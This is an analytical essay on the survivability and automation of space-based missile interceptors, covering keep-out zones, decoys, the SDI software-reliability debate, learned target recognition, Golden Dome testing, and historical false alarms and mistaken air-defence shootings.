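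The carriers would also have orbited too far apart to help one another much, although those in the larger constellation planned for after 2000 might have been able to. SDI officials replied that a combination of protective measures could make the system highly survivable. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that flat predictions either way lacked credibility, because the result would depend on the details of both sides' weapons and tactics. It had repeatedly asked the SDI organisation and its contractors for an analysis of space mines, and concluded that nobody had done an adequate one.

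### Buying time with distance

A defender can also get more warning by keeping other spacecraft further away. In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment judged that keep-out zones could protect some satellites if the owner was willing and able to defend the zones. Without them, an enemy could place a space mine beside every important military satellite in peacetime. A large enough zone would keep short-range mines too far away to do damage. It would give much less protection against lasers, fast interceptors and long-range mines, which could attack from outside the zone.

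With the interceptors from the worked example, the zone would need a radius of about 105 kilometres for a computer to fire all five shots, or about 280 kilometres for a person who takes 45 seconds. These rough estimates assume that the attacker fires from the edge of the zone, the platform notices immediately, and its last shot has to hit while the incoming weapon is still one kilometre away. Keeping the person would therefore add about 170 kilometres to the radius and make the zone's volume roughly 18 times as large.

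Whether anybody can have that much space depends on the orbit. Satellites in geostationary orbit all move the same way at the same speed, and in the 1980s their owners already kept them several degrees apart to prevent radio interference. One degree of that orbit is about 740 kilometres, so a zone of 280 kilometres would have fitted. In low orbit, satellites cross one another's paths at several kilometres a second, and harmless ones would constantly pass through a zone that size. Even in the 1980s, the Office doubted that keep-out zones were technically possible at the altitudes most satellites used.

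This is a problem for space-based interceptors, which have to fly low to reach missiles in the boost phase. At low altitudes, it is hardest for a defender to gain time by keeping other objects at a distance, and a computer that treated every entry into the zone as an attack would shoot at more harmless objects than at any other altitude.

### How an attacker would exploit an automatic defender

The simplest way to defeat a platform with five interceptors is to send more than one attacker. Suppose the platform has time to fire all five and can check whether each has hit before it fires the next. Its chance of survival is 0.99 against one attacker, 0.91 against two, 0.68 against three, 0.34 against four and 0.08 against five. If six attack, at least one always gets through. A person with ten minutes of warning would do no better than the computer, because the platform would still have only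 five interceptors.

Most of those attackers can be decoys, such as balloons. If the platform cannot tell a balloon from a weapon, one weapon with four balloons is as dangerous to it as five weapons. When the attacker buys more balloons, the defender has to buy more interceptors.

A rival could also bait the platform slowly, in peacetime, by sending cheap satellites one at a time across the line that triggers its defences. The platform would use an average of 1.7 shots to destroy each satellite, so about three would empty its magazine, and the rival would learn exactly what provokes a response. An officer would probably become suspicious after the first, but a computer with a fixed rule would react the same way every time. Programmers could require a person's approval after the first shot, but then the automatic defence would cover only that shot, and an attacker would need just one bait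 and one weapon.

If a platform carries interceptors meant for missiles, each one it fires to defend itself leaves one fewer to fire at missiles. A carrier that used all ten of its interceptors to save itself would survive with none left, which would suit an enemy about to launch missiles beneath it. The Office of Technology Assessment foresaw in 1988 that the Soviet Union could choose orbits that gave its weapons a brief local advantage in numbers. Soviet forces could then destroy or exhaust the carriers in range of their missile fields at a moment of their choosing. Steven Hildreth of the Congressional Research Service wrote in *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988) that many observers might agree that the survival of individual satellites matters less than whether the system can still do its job. By that standard, a rule that protects each platform no matter how many interceptors it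 uses may weaken the defence.

An attacker may instead stay just below the level that triggers a response. A mine can wait a kilometre outside the keep-out zone, and a ground-based laser can degrade a sensor a little at a time. The 1988 study raised the possibility of occasional "potshots" at the carriers, which would wear the system down without an open war. Making the trigger more sensitive would help against such attacks but make the platform easier to bait into firing, and making it less sensitive would do the reverse. Any fixed setting will be vulnerable to one or the other, and an enemy can find out which by testing it.

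Jamming is the one countermeasure that clearly favours automation. If an enemy blocks the radio link, an automatic platform can still fire, while one that needs permission for each shot cannot, however much warning it has. But the automatic platform then depends entirely on its own sensors, which the enemy may also be able to dazzle or deceive, and nobody on the ground can correct it. Engineers can make the link harder to break. The Office of Technology Assessment listed stronger transmitters, more directional antennas and signals spread over a wide range of frequencies, as well as encryption to stop an enemy from sending false commands. These measures have limits, but they reduce the number of situations in which a platform must either fire without human permission or not fire at all.

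### Brilliant Pebbles: survival through numbers

Brilliant Pebbles, a plan from the late 1980s, was meant to survive attack by dispersing thousands of interceptors in separate orbits. If 3,000 interceptors were grouped on 300 carriers, ten to each, thirty successful attacks on the carriers would eliminate 300 interceptors, or 10 per cent of the total. If the interceptors flew separately, thirty successful attacks would eliminate 1 per cent.

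The design also addressed a weakness that critics had found in the earlier plan. According to Hildreth, they charged that it included so few sensor satellites that losing only a few could make the mission unlikely to succeed. The pebbles did their own sensing and computing, so destroying a small group of satellites would not blind the rest. Once people had activated the constellation, destroying the command post or jamming its signals would not stop the interceptors already in orbit.

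Independence from people on the ground therefore helped the system survive by removing central targets, not by allowing faster decisions than a person could make. The benefit had little to do with self-defence fire. A pebble destroys things by colliding with them, so one that fired itself at an attacker would also be destroyed. At best the defender would trade one interceptor for one weapon, which is worthwhile only if the weapon costs more than the interceptor or threatens something more valuable.

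Having many interceptors also protects the constellation as a whole better than it protects any one part, since an attacker can still open a gap by disabling the few interceptors above a launch site and those about to arrive. People also still had to send the order that activated the pebbles. An enemy who blocked that order in time could have kept the entire constellation inactive. The defender could have avoided this by activating it well before any attack, but that would also have made a mistake more likely.

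### Protection that does not require a shot

Large numbers of cheap satellites can also protect functions other than interception. In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment, considering communications and navigation, expected that advanced weapons could overwhelm the defences of a large military satellite, but that attacking many small ones might cost more than it was worth. Companies now launch communications satellites by the thousand, so this finding has held up well.

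The same logic is less certain to apply to interceptors, which are not especially cheap at the American Physical Society's prices of $20 million to $32 million each. According to Hildreth, critics of SDI argued that the Soviet Union could attack parts of the system with inexpensive sounding rockets (which scientists use to carry instruments to high altitude) fitted with moderately advanced guidance. Large numbers protect a constellation only while replacing a satellite costs the defender no more than destroying it costs the attacker, and cheaper launches would help both sides.

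Spares are useful mainly after the shooting has stopped or the defender has destroyed the attacker's weapons. An enemy who can destroy a working satellite can usually destroy its replacement once that starts work. Satellites launched from the ground after an attack would also arrive too late for tasks that cannot be interrupted, such as missile warning. Spares already in orbit do better. They can stay dormant inside simple armour, and the defender can surround them with cheap decoys because the armour's plain shape is easy to copy.

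The Office thought deception was the only passive measure likely to work against every kind of anti-satellite weapon. A defender can always use a spare satellite as a convincing decoy, but the Office could not establish whether a convincing decoy could cost much less than the satellite it imitated, or much less than an attacker would spend to inspect or destroy it. It thought decoys were most promising for small, light satellites, which are easier to copy.

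Evasion is also easier for small satellites. To keep dodging an interceptor, a satellite needs roughly the same acceleration and total capacity to change velocity as the interceptor, which can be very light because it carries so little. A platform that accelerated at one hundredth of a g for 100 seconds would move about 500 metres, and a homing interceptor could easily correct for that. The move might still avoid a cloud of pellets aimed at the platform's predicted position, or force a space mine to follow and so reveal what it was doing.

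Hardening, which means building satellites to withstand damage, works best against weak weapons and distant explosions. NASA developed comet-probe shields that could stop a tenth of a gram of dust striking at 70 kilometres a second. That impact carries about 245,000 joules, less than a hundredth of the energy of a one-kilogram object at orbital speed. As weapons improve, shielding costs generally rise faster than weapon costs. Hardening can still force an attacker to use one nuclear warhead on each satellite instead of damaging several with one.

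The closest alternative to arming a platform is to give it an escort, a separate spacecraft that carries the weapons. A large sensor satellite can then keep its fuel and power for its own work, and an interceptor carrier can keep its interceptors for missiles. If the escort flies between the platform and a suspicious satellite, it may detect an attack sooner and need less time to reach the incoming weapon. It can also inspect the satellite for days beforehand, which gives people better evidence for their decisions. But an enemy can bait or saturate an escort as easily as an armed platform, and a mine that explodes at close range defeats both. The orbiting "space control weapons" that the United States acknowledged in September 2026 may or may not include escorts.

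Several of these measures need a fast response, which a computer can provide without firing at anybody. In the attack with 20 seconds of warning, a computer gets one shot and the platform survives with a probability of 0.6. If the computer instead releases four decoys, and the attacker cannot tell them from the platform and picks one of the five objects at random, the platform survives with a probability of 0.8. A false alarm would use up the four decoys but would not destroy another country's satellite.

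Decoys released at the last moment cannot help against a mine, which gives no time to release them. The Office of Technology Assessment added that decoys released during an attack would often lack the time to lure a nuclear weapon far enough away. Automatic decoys, evasive manoeuvres and sensor shutters would still provide much of the benefit of a fast response against a weapon that has to hit its target directly. A government could use them in peacetime with far less risk than automatic gunfire, and people would still decide whether to shoot.

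## Can the software be trusted if it cannot be tested in a real attack?

The estimates of decision time and survival all depend on the computer doing what its designers intended. The best-known argument against relying on this is *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), eight short essays that the computer scientist David Parnas submitted when he resigned from a Pentagon panel on SDI's computers. Parnas objected to the battle management software, which would identify targets and assign weapons to them. He had no general objection to weapons research and had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft.

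### Parnas's argument

Testing software on some inputs does not show that it will work on similar ones, because changing one digit can send the program down a path that nobody has tried. By contrast, an engineer who has tested a bridge with loads of ten and twenty tonnes can be fairly confident about fifteen, because a small change in load causes a small change in stress. Testing every path is impractical for any useful program. The Office of Technology Assessment cited a calculation that checking every sum of two numbers on an eight-digit calculator, at one a second, would take 1.3 billion years. A computer checking a billion a second would need about 15 months, but adding a third number to each sum would raise that to 250 million years.

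SDI's programmers would also have to work without knowing the threat. How a program recognises a missile, how often it samples its sensors and how it filters out noise all depend on assumptions about the target. The Soviet Union could change some of the target's features on the day of the battle. Parnas expected this to cause subtle but fatal errors.

Realistic tests normally expose software errors. Even a minor change to an aircraft's software requires long ground tests and then flights in near-battle conditions, and faults still appear in combat. The software for weapons in orbit could not be tested as realistically, because nobody could stage a Soviet missile attack.

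The software also could not be repaired during a missile attack, which would be over before anyone had found the fault. Parnas argued that large programs become reliable only through use and correction in the field. The Navy had sent programmers to its ships by helicopter to make such corrections, and trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

Designers can sometimes make a program keep working despite faults. Parnas had seen this succeed only where past experience showed which failures to expect, the failures were rare and independent, the computers had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold in a missile attack. The extra protection can also cause problems. In April 1981 a backup program failed to synchronise with the space shuttle's four main computers, and NASA had to postpone the shuttle's first flight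 by two days.

Parnas concluded that nobody could ever be confident that the software would work. This claim is more modest than saying the software would fail, and harder to refute, because even if the program happened to be correct, its owners would have no good grounds for trusting it.

### Smaller parts and simulated wars

The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, published its report that December. *Summer Study 1985* (1985) judged the software feasible, but conceded that it would contain errors and could not be tested at full scale short of war. It also criticised SDI's contractors for designing the sensors and weapons first and treating the software as an accessory.

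The panel wanted to replace central control with loosely coordinated "battle groups". Sensors and weapons within a few hundred kilometres of one another would handle their own part of the battle and send only summaries to higher command. Two weapons would sometimes fire at the same missile, so the panel estimated that this design would require about 20 per cent more shots than perfect coordination. But testers could examine one group and infer how the rest would perform. Planners already reasoned this way about nuclear missiles. If a missile hits its target in 16 tests out of 20, they can apply that success rate to the whole force, because one missile's malfunction does not normally cause another's.

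Splitting the system into largely independent groups deals well with the problem of size and partly makes up for the lack of a full test. It also makes the lack of repair time less serious, since a fault in one group need not disable the others. But it does not deal with the unknown threat, because a new decoy that fooled one group would fool every group running the same program. The panel suggested using software from different suppliers, which would help only if the suppliers made different assumptions about the decoys. It also accepted that some coordination, such as sharing out targets in the middle of their flight, was too valuable to give up, and that testers would have to rely on simulation for that part.

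*Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), published by the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that supported SDI, also favoured decentralisation and put more weight on simulation. A program handles data from a simulator just as it would handle the same data from a real attack, so testers could run it through many attacks, including unlikely ones. They could also insert errors to see whether it recovered. The paper cited Delta 180, a 1986 experiment in which an American spacecraft intercepted a rocket in space using about a million lines of code. Programmers had written the code in six months, and it worked the first time.

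Simulation allows many more tests and is some substitute for experience, but it is only as good as the guesses about the enemy built into it. A program can succeed in a million simulated battles and still fail in a real attack if every simulation makes the same wrong assumption about Soviet decoys. Delta 180 did not have this problem because the Americans supplied both the target and the interceptor.

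The Heritage Foundation also accused critics of a double standard, since the United States relied on its nuclear missiles without ever having launched a full-scale attack to test them. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands certainty, but it is weaker against Parnas's argument, because nuclear missiles do not have to tell real targets from false ones while an enemy tries to confuse them.

### The 1988 finding

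The Office of Technology Assessment's advisory panel included both Parnas and Charles Seitz, a member of the Eastport group. In 1988 the office found a "significant probability" that the software would fail catastrophically the first time the system was used in a war. It used "significant" to mean large enough to take seriously, and gave no figure. It defined a catastrophic failure as the loss of at least 90 per cent of expected performance, so a defence designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would have failed catastrophically if it destroyed 1,000 or fewer.

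Supporters of SDI often pointed to the American telephone network as proof that huge computer systems could be dependable. The Office replied that engineers had improved the network over about a century, that they could predict the traffic and route calls around a faulty exchange, and that callers were not trying to destroy it. Even so, engineers at Bell Laboratories reported roughly one error in every thousand lines of newly installed software. At that rate, the four to six million lines that SDI's managers expected to need for battle management would initially contain 4,000 to 6,000 errors, though most might be harmless.

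The Soviet Union could also have forced revisions to the software by introducing new countermeasures, and each revision could have introduced new errors and required another round of tests. SDI officials answered that they could manage these problems, and that the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis air defence system had entered service without complete tests.

The Office had the stronger argument. Decentralisation and simulation would both have improved the software, but neither could show how it would respond to something its designers had not imagined.

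### Failing to fire and firing wrongly

Most of this debate was about a defence that fails to fire when it should. The Office measured catastrophic failure by the warheads that got through. It discussed wrongful firing more briefly, as a question of safety, and noted that an unsafe system might destroy a satellite, a space station or a shuttle.

The Heritage paper considered accidental activation but said it would do little harm because interceptors without heat shields would burn up in the atmosphere. That may protect people on the ground, but not a spacecraft in the interceptor's path. The paper also relied on a human commander to authorise firing, a safeguard that fully automatic fire would remove.

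The risk of accidental war depends mainly on wrongful firing, which makes the Eastport design look less attractive. In a constellation of 100 equal groups, the defence loses only about 1 per cent of its strength if one group fails to fire, but a single group firing wrongly means that the country that owns it has attacked something. If each group independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing wrongly in a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1 per cent. Requiring two groups to agree before either fires would reduce that risk, but would make missed shots more likely and bring back some of the coordination that the panel wanted to avoid.

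In one respect, wrongful firing is easier to test for than performance in a real attack, because it can happen on an ordinary day. A government could lock the weapons, run the program during real launches, and count how often it would have fired. If the program makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. There are roughly 300 launches to orbit a year, so three years without a mistake would show only that the error rate was below about 1 in 300, which still allows about one wrongful shot a year. Showing that the program would fire wrongly less than once a century would take about 90,000 launches without a mistake, or 300 years.

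Nearly all of those launches would also take place in peacetime. In a crisis, rivals may move their satellites, jam radio links and test missiles, so the software would receive unfamiliar data when a mistake would be most dangerous.

### What learned systems change

In machine learning, developers show a program many labelled examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until it labels them correctly, so nobody writes the rule it ends up using. Parnas was criticising an older kind of artificial intelligence, in which programmers copied experts' rules of thumb and added another whenever one failed. He found the results hard to predict. He also asked whether any human expert could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight, since otherwise programmers would have no expert to copy.

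Learned systems do not need such an expert. They may find patterns in an object's brightness, temperature and movement that nobody could have described, and so identify targets better than hand-written rules. But they need examples, and nobody has recordings of a full Russian or Chinese attack with its wartime decoys. Developers have to use test flights and simulations instead, so Parnas's problem of the unknown threat remains as a gap in the training data.

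Golden Dome's planners want this technology to help control weapons fire. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) reports that Pentagon slides included an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", which officials did not explain in detail. At a separate event, Dan Wald of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton described moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and cutting the number needed from a dozen to two. He also said that the computer would give recommendations, but if a person must accept a recommendation before anything fires, that person is still in the loop.

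In February 2026 Marcia Holmes, the programme's deputy director, was more cautious, saying she expected artificial intelligence to sort large amounts of data and quickly present options to decision-makers, according to Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome ‘affordability’ hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI*. That same week, a Pentagon unit asked companies for sensors that could distinguish lethal payloads from debris and countermeasures. It wanted prototypes ready for the laboratory within six to eight months of a contract and for a demonstration in orbit within 12 to 24 months.

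The errors of a learned system are hard to predict because a good score on familiar examples is weak evidence of how it will classify unfamiliar objects, which it may still label with high confidence. An opponent can also search for these errors. Researchers showed in 2013 that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture could make a learned system misidentify it. An enemy that stole a copy of the target identifier, or trained a similar one, could test thousands of decoy designs on a computer and build the one that worked best. The result might be a balloon that looks like a warhead, or a covering that disguises a warhead as a balloon. A third country that wanted to provoke a shot might use the same method to make a harmless satellite look like an attacker.

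This is harder than changing a picture, because a decoy has to be light, survive the launch and deceive several kinds of sensor at once. Opponents can fool hand-written rules too. But engineers can read those rules and list the objects that will satisfy them, whereas even the owner of a learned system has no such list.

Retraining can correct a known weakness, but it also produces a different program. The Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1988 that after programmers modify a component, its earlier record of failures no longer applies. A learned system could lose its record this way every few weeks. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders*, an opinion article from 2026, recommends that systems record their observations and confidence, the options they considered and how they scored them, and the version of the model that was running. Investigators would need those records after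 a wrongful shot, although the records could not prevent it.

### How Golden Dome is testing its software

Plans shown to industry in 2025 called for much more frequent tests. Defense One reported that the Pentagon wanted companies to do more of the testing themselves, and one person who attended suggested testing parts separately before testing them together. Interceptors could also be tested on short flights into space that don't reach orbit, which would be cheaper and quicker.

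The Eastport panel would have approved of testing the parts separately, but only if they worked independently. The slides instead described "seamless integration" that would connect "any sensor" to "any shooter". Connecting Golden Dome's parts this closely would make a test of any one part less informative about the whole system.

In June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the first milestone test had been a complete success. He said an autonomous system had found, targeted and destroyed drones and cruise missiles, according to NDTV Profit's *What Is Golden Dome?* (2026). DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the programme's early large-scale tests aimed to check the software and the links between sensors and weapons. These achievements are useful, but the announcement did not indicate that the system had to hold fire at something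 harmless, and tests against drones show little about how it would judge a rocket or an approaching satellite.

NDTV Profit also reported that the Pentagon expects only a demonstration under ideal conditions by the end of 2028, and that Hegseth has moved to limit the office that tests weapons independently. The most valuable test of a learned system uses decoys and harmless objects that outsiders have designed and the developers have never seen, and that office would be a natural choice to run it. Testers would need to report missed targets and wrongful shots separately, because a single accuracy score could hide a dangerous number of either.

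### What a mathematical proof can show

Testing checks a program on only some of its possible inputs, but a proof can cover all of them. In formal verification, engineers specify what the program must do and prove mathematically that it always does so under stated assumptions. In 1985 Parnas had seen proofs only for programs of well under 500 lines. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft reply from the files of the artificial intelligence researcher John McCarthy, objected that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. Later work has supported this objection. In 2009 researchers completed a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, which had about 8,700 lines of code.

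Parnas's other objection was that the specification itself might be wrong or incomplete, and larger proofs do not resolve this. Suppose the specification requires an interceptor to fire when a rocket's plume is as bright as an intercontinental missile's, its predicted course crosses the United States, and nobody has announced the launch. If a country then launches a satellite without notice on a rocket that meets these conditions, the program will fire on it by mistake, even though the proof is sound. It will repeat the mistake whenever the same conditions occur.

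A more careful specification may not help. During the boost phase, an attack and a satellite launch can produce the same sensor readings. A program that has only those readings must treat the two alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. Proving that the program meets its specification would not fix this, though better sensors or information from outside the system might.

Learned systems make the specification even harder to write. Engineers train a program on examples largely because they cannot define exactly what a warhead looks like to a sensor. They can sometimes prove that small changes in the readings will not alter how the program labels a particular object, but an enemy can build a decoy whose readings differ by more than the proof covers.

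Proof works best for rules about the machine itself. Engineers could aim to prove that the firing program never sends the command to fire without a valid permission code, or after the permission has expired. The program can check both conditions from its own records, without judging what a distant rocket is for. Such a proof would still assume that the hardware works and that no enemy has stolen the permission code.

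## How often have warning systems and automatic defences been wrong?

No nuclear attack has come since warning systems began operating in about 1960, so every alarm of one has been false. Air defence crews do face real missiles, but they have also shot down friendly jets and an airliner. People caught some of the errors in both kinds of system, though they also caused some of them.

### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

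Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system tracks 10,000 events a day, such as rocket launches, satellite manoeuvres, falling debris and flashes of sunlight, and misclassifies one in a million as an attack. It will produce 0.01 false alarms a day, or about 3.7 a year. Suppose also that a real attack comes on one day in 100,000, or about once in 270 years, and that the system always detects it. In 100,000 days there will be about 1,000 false alarms and one real one. With no other information, the chance that any given alarm is real is therefore roughly one in 1,000, even though the system correctly classifies 99.9999 per cent of harmless events.

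Requiring a second sensor to report the same event before an alarm is raised can greatly reduce false alarms. If the second sensor is as accurate as the first and their mistakes are unrelated, both will misread only one event in a trillion. Even a second sensor that misread one event in 1,000 would make false alarms as rare as real attacks.

Most of the improvement disappears if whatever causes an error in the first sensor also tends to cause one in the second.

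| Arrangement | False alarms | False alarms for each real attack |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 3.7 a year | 1,000 |
| Two sensors, unrelated errors | one in about 270,000 years | 0.001 |
| Two sensors, 1% of the first one's errors shared | one in 27 years | 10 |
| Two sensors, 10% of the first one's errors shared | one in 2.7 years | 100 |

Requiring two sensors to agree also means missing more attacks. If each independently detects 95 per cent of attacks, both will detect only about 90 per cent.

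A crisis makes an attack more likely, but it also brings more activity that a sensor can misread. If the chance of attack rose to one day in 100 with no other change, half of the single sensor's alarms would be real. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, contrasts the six to 20 missiles that American operators typically see in a quiet shift with the hundreds that may fly in a day of war. If the number of events and the error rate each rose tenfold as well, the single sensor would give one false alarm a day, or 100 for each real attack.

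### Alarms of nuclear attack

The best public count covers the 18 months to June 1980 and comes from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). Duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors. They held another 147, about two a week, on detections that might have threatened North America. Four alarms reached the next level, a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers and can set off protective measures. None reached the last level, which brings in the president.

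Three of the four were mistakes. The other involved real missiles, which the Soviet Union had launched from near the Kuril Islands to train its troops.

At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, a military aide at the White House. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) reports that one of three radars on the West Coast had detected, "with high confidence", a submarine-launched missile that would land off Oregon. An automatic defence that needed only one radar would have fired. The duty officer considered raising the alert but decided against it, because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

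Hart and Goldwater later blamed a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. Two days after the alarm, Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, had thought a falling Soviet object less probable, and noted that the software was supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles. But he also described a case from a few weeks earlier in which another radar reported a track with high confidence. The track was accurate, but the object was a piece of space debris, so operators can misidentify an object even when the sensor locates it correctly.

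On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that warns of attack, falsely showed a mass raid that included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software simulating an attack had moved from a test into the live display, and NORAD could not reproduce the precise fault. Newspapers had reported instead that somebody loaded the wrong tape.

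Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explained the false alarm to President Jimmy Carter in a memo attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Other command posts received some satellite and radar data directly, and because that data showed no attack, officers there noticed the contradiction within a minute. They conclusively rejected the alarm in less than six minutes, although the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without him on board.

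An automatic trigger connected to NORAD's display would have fired at missiles that did not exist, but one connected directly to the sensors would not. Where a weapon gets its data can therefore matter as much as the quality of the sensors.

A faulty chip in the equipment that sent messages from NORAD to other command posts caused the June 1980 alarms. NORAD constantly transmitted a message reporting zero missiles to check that the lines worked, and the chip replaced some zeros with twos. On 3 June the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines.

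Officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong because the sensors showed no launches, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. A computer could make all three checks almost instantly, but only if its programmers had thought to include them. Without them, an automatic system might have acted on the first message. The fault corrupted missile counts and supplied no tracks, so it could not have aimed an interceptor, but it could have activated a constellation that was waiting for a warning.

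The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came from the sensors themselves. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of a bunker near Moscow, received satellite warnings of one American missile launch, then of four more. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) think that high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. The sun, the base and the satellite happened to line up that night.

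Petrov reported the alarm as false because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and he distrusted the new satellites. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radars showed nothing unusual. Accepting the alarm would not by itself have launched Soviet missiles, because there were several levels of command above him. An automatic defence that relied on the satellite warnings would probably have fired. The repeated warnings might have raised its estimated probability of an attack, even though all five apparently had the same cause.

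Forden and colleagues report that the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite with a different viewing angle the following year. This is a good remedy for reflected sunlight, because the glare should not affect both satellites at once. A second satellite with nearly the same view would have offered much less protection.

### How much the people helped

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system had worked in June 1980, because people recognised the computer's error before anyone did anything irreversible. They did not think the United States had come close to nuclear war. They considered sending crews to their bombers a reasonable precaution, because the aircraft would have had only minutes to escape a real attack.

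A later reconstruction, *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), is less reassuring. NORAD gave an all-clear about three minutes after the first false reading, but officers at the Pentagon convened a conference 11 minutes later and then raised its level. A command aircraft in the Pacific took off, and the alert ended only after 33 minutes. When the error returned on 6 June, Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to their aircraft, although NORAD had been trying to reproduce the fault.

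Part of the explanation is that the duty officer had instructions to alert the crews on any indication of an attack. A person following that rule adds little judgment. After June, the officer usually had to compare NORAD's message with data that came directly from the sensors.

The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, doubts that the same people would have been as calm in worse circumstances. If the Soviet Union had tested missiles at the same moment, or relations had been more tense, officers might have launched the bombers. This seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from the false alarms having ended safely. In November 1979 and June 1980, people had contradictory evidence, and nobody expected war that day.

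These cases also cast doubt on the idea that a person could supervise defensive fire against missiles in the boost phase. In November 1979, officers needed about a minute to notice something wrong and several more to be certain. In the earlier worked example, a person had at most 150 seconds to decide and often had no time at all, so the human check that worked in 1979 would usually have finished too late for firing to be useful.

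A boost-phase defence also could not wait for confirmation from a second type of sensor. The American warning system checks detections by infrared satellites against radar, which tracks the object itself. Hart and Goldwater noted that the northern radars would detect intercontinental missiles several minutes after the satellites did. By then the boost phase would be nearly or completely over. The defence could compare detections from several satellites with different viewing angles, which helps to rule out false alarms caused by sunlight but not those caused by a harmless space launch that looks like an attack.

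Petrov's reasoning would also work badly as a rule for a computer. An attack from North Korea might consist of only a few missiles, so a computer programmed to treat five missiles as too few for a real attack would ignore one of the main threats that Golden Dome is meant to stop.

### Accepting false warnings to gain time

Hayes analysed an instruction that US Strategic Command, which commands American nuclear forces, issued in 2011 and later released with parts blacked out. The instruction, which may since have been replaced, treats the balance between detecting events and reporting false ones as adjustable, but accepts that the possibility of a false report "can never be eliminated".

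It sets different standards for two kinds of warning. Strategic warning, which supports decisions about nuclear war, must be timely, accurate, continuous and "unambiguous". Warning of shorter-range missiles aimed at forces in a particular region follows a policy misleadingly called "assured" warning. Those missiles arrive so soon that commanders prefer a quick report to a certain one, and accept more false reports as a result.

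The instruction does not apply this trade-off to strategic warning, where an error could contribute to a decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither standard would fit a space-based interceptor well, because it has as little time to act as a regional defence but may be firing at a nuclear power's rocket.

Hayes also doubts that the stricter standard is realistic, since information in a real conflict is rarely unambiguous. Regional and strategic warning share satellites and ground stations, so one fault can affect both. Some safeguards can also be relaxed in a crisis or war. In peacetime an operator at a regional warning station must take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the button twice, but the site's commander may then waive the second action.

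### Mistaken shootings by air defences

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, attributes the disaster to the ship's Aegis system, which she writes had identified the airliner as a fighter, and to a crew that trusted the system too much. The Navy's inquiry, however, found that Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship.

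If the inquiry was right, a computer using the altitude data directly would not have made the crew's mistake. However, the airliner was approaching a ship that was already fighting Iranian boats, and it did not answer the ship's warnings. A computer programmed to treat those facts as sufficient evidence would still have fired and killed the same people.

The Patriot shootings during the 2003 invasion of Iraq are a clearer case of machine error. American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the system mistook each aircraft for an incoming missile. A fully automatic battery would also have fired, probably sooner. Kania describes the system as highly automated and blames the crews' naive trust and inadequate preparation. She connects this with automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's recommendation.

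In December 2024, machine and human errors reinforced each other when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American jets returning to an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. The Navy's investigation, published a year later, found that the ship had also targeted a third jet but had not fired at it, according to Military Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

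TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains that the crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group then attacking ships in the area. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the data link had dropped out repeatedly and that the system for recognising friendly aircraft had several faults. The people on watch did not clearly understand which of that system's functions still worked.

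Investigators still faulted the captain, calling the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. The U.S. Navy also blamed a lack of joint training and the failure of others aboard the cruiser to object forcefully. A military lawyer was the first person in the carrier's strike group to notice that the supposed missile was marked as friendly on the display. Someone then demanded over the radio that the cruiser stop shooting, but the officer supervising the battle did not order a halt for almost five minutes.

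An automatic system that received the same false identification would presumably have fired, perhaps at all three jets. A system designed to hold fire when it detected a fault in its recognition equipment might have saved the aircraft, but it might also have let a real cruise missile through.

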